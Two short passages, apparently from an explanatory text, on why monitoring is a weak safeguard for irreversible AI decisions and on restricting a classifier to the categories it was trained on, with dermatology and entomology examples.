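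Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people can discover and correct an error in time. A dermatologist may still catch a missed melanoma at a follow-up visit, though the delay can be dangerous. Nobody can reverse a strike on a school, and Opinio Juris notes that technical experts have repeatedly warned against using such AI systems for decisions that can cause irreversible harm. Monitoring is a weak safeguard for such decisions, because people would have to learn from failures that should not happen even once.

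A user can sometimes change the procedure so that the classifier receives only the categories it was trained on. An entomologist could remove leaves and unlisted insects before the camera photographs them, and a clinic could use its classifier only after a dermatologist has confirmed that a lesion is one of the three known kinds. The clinic would then have to measure how often dermatologists mistake other diseases for one of the three, and the classifier would save them less time.
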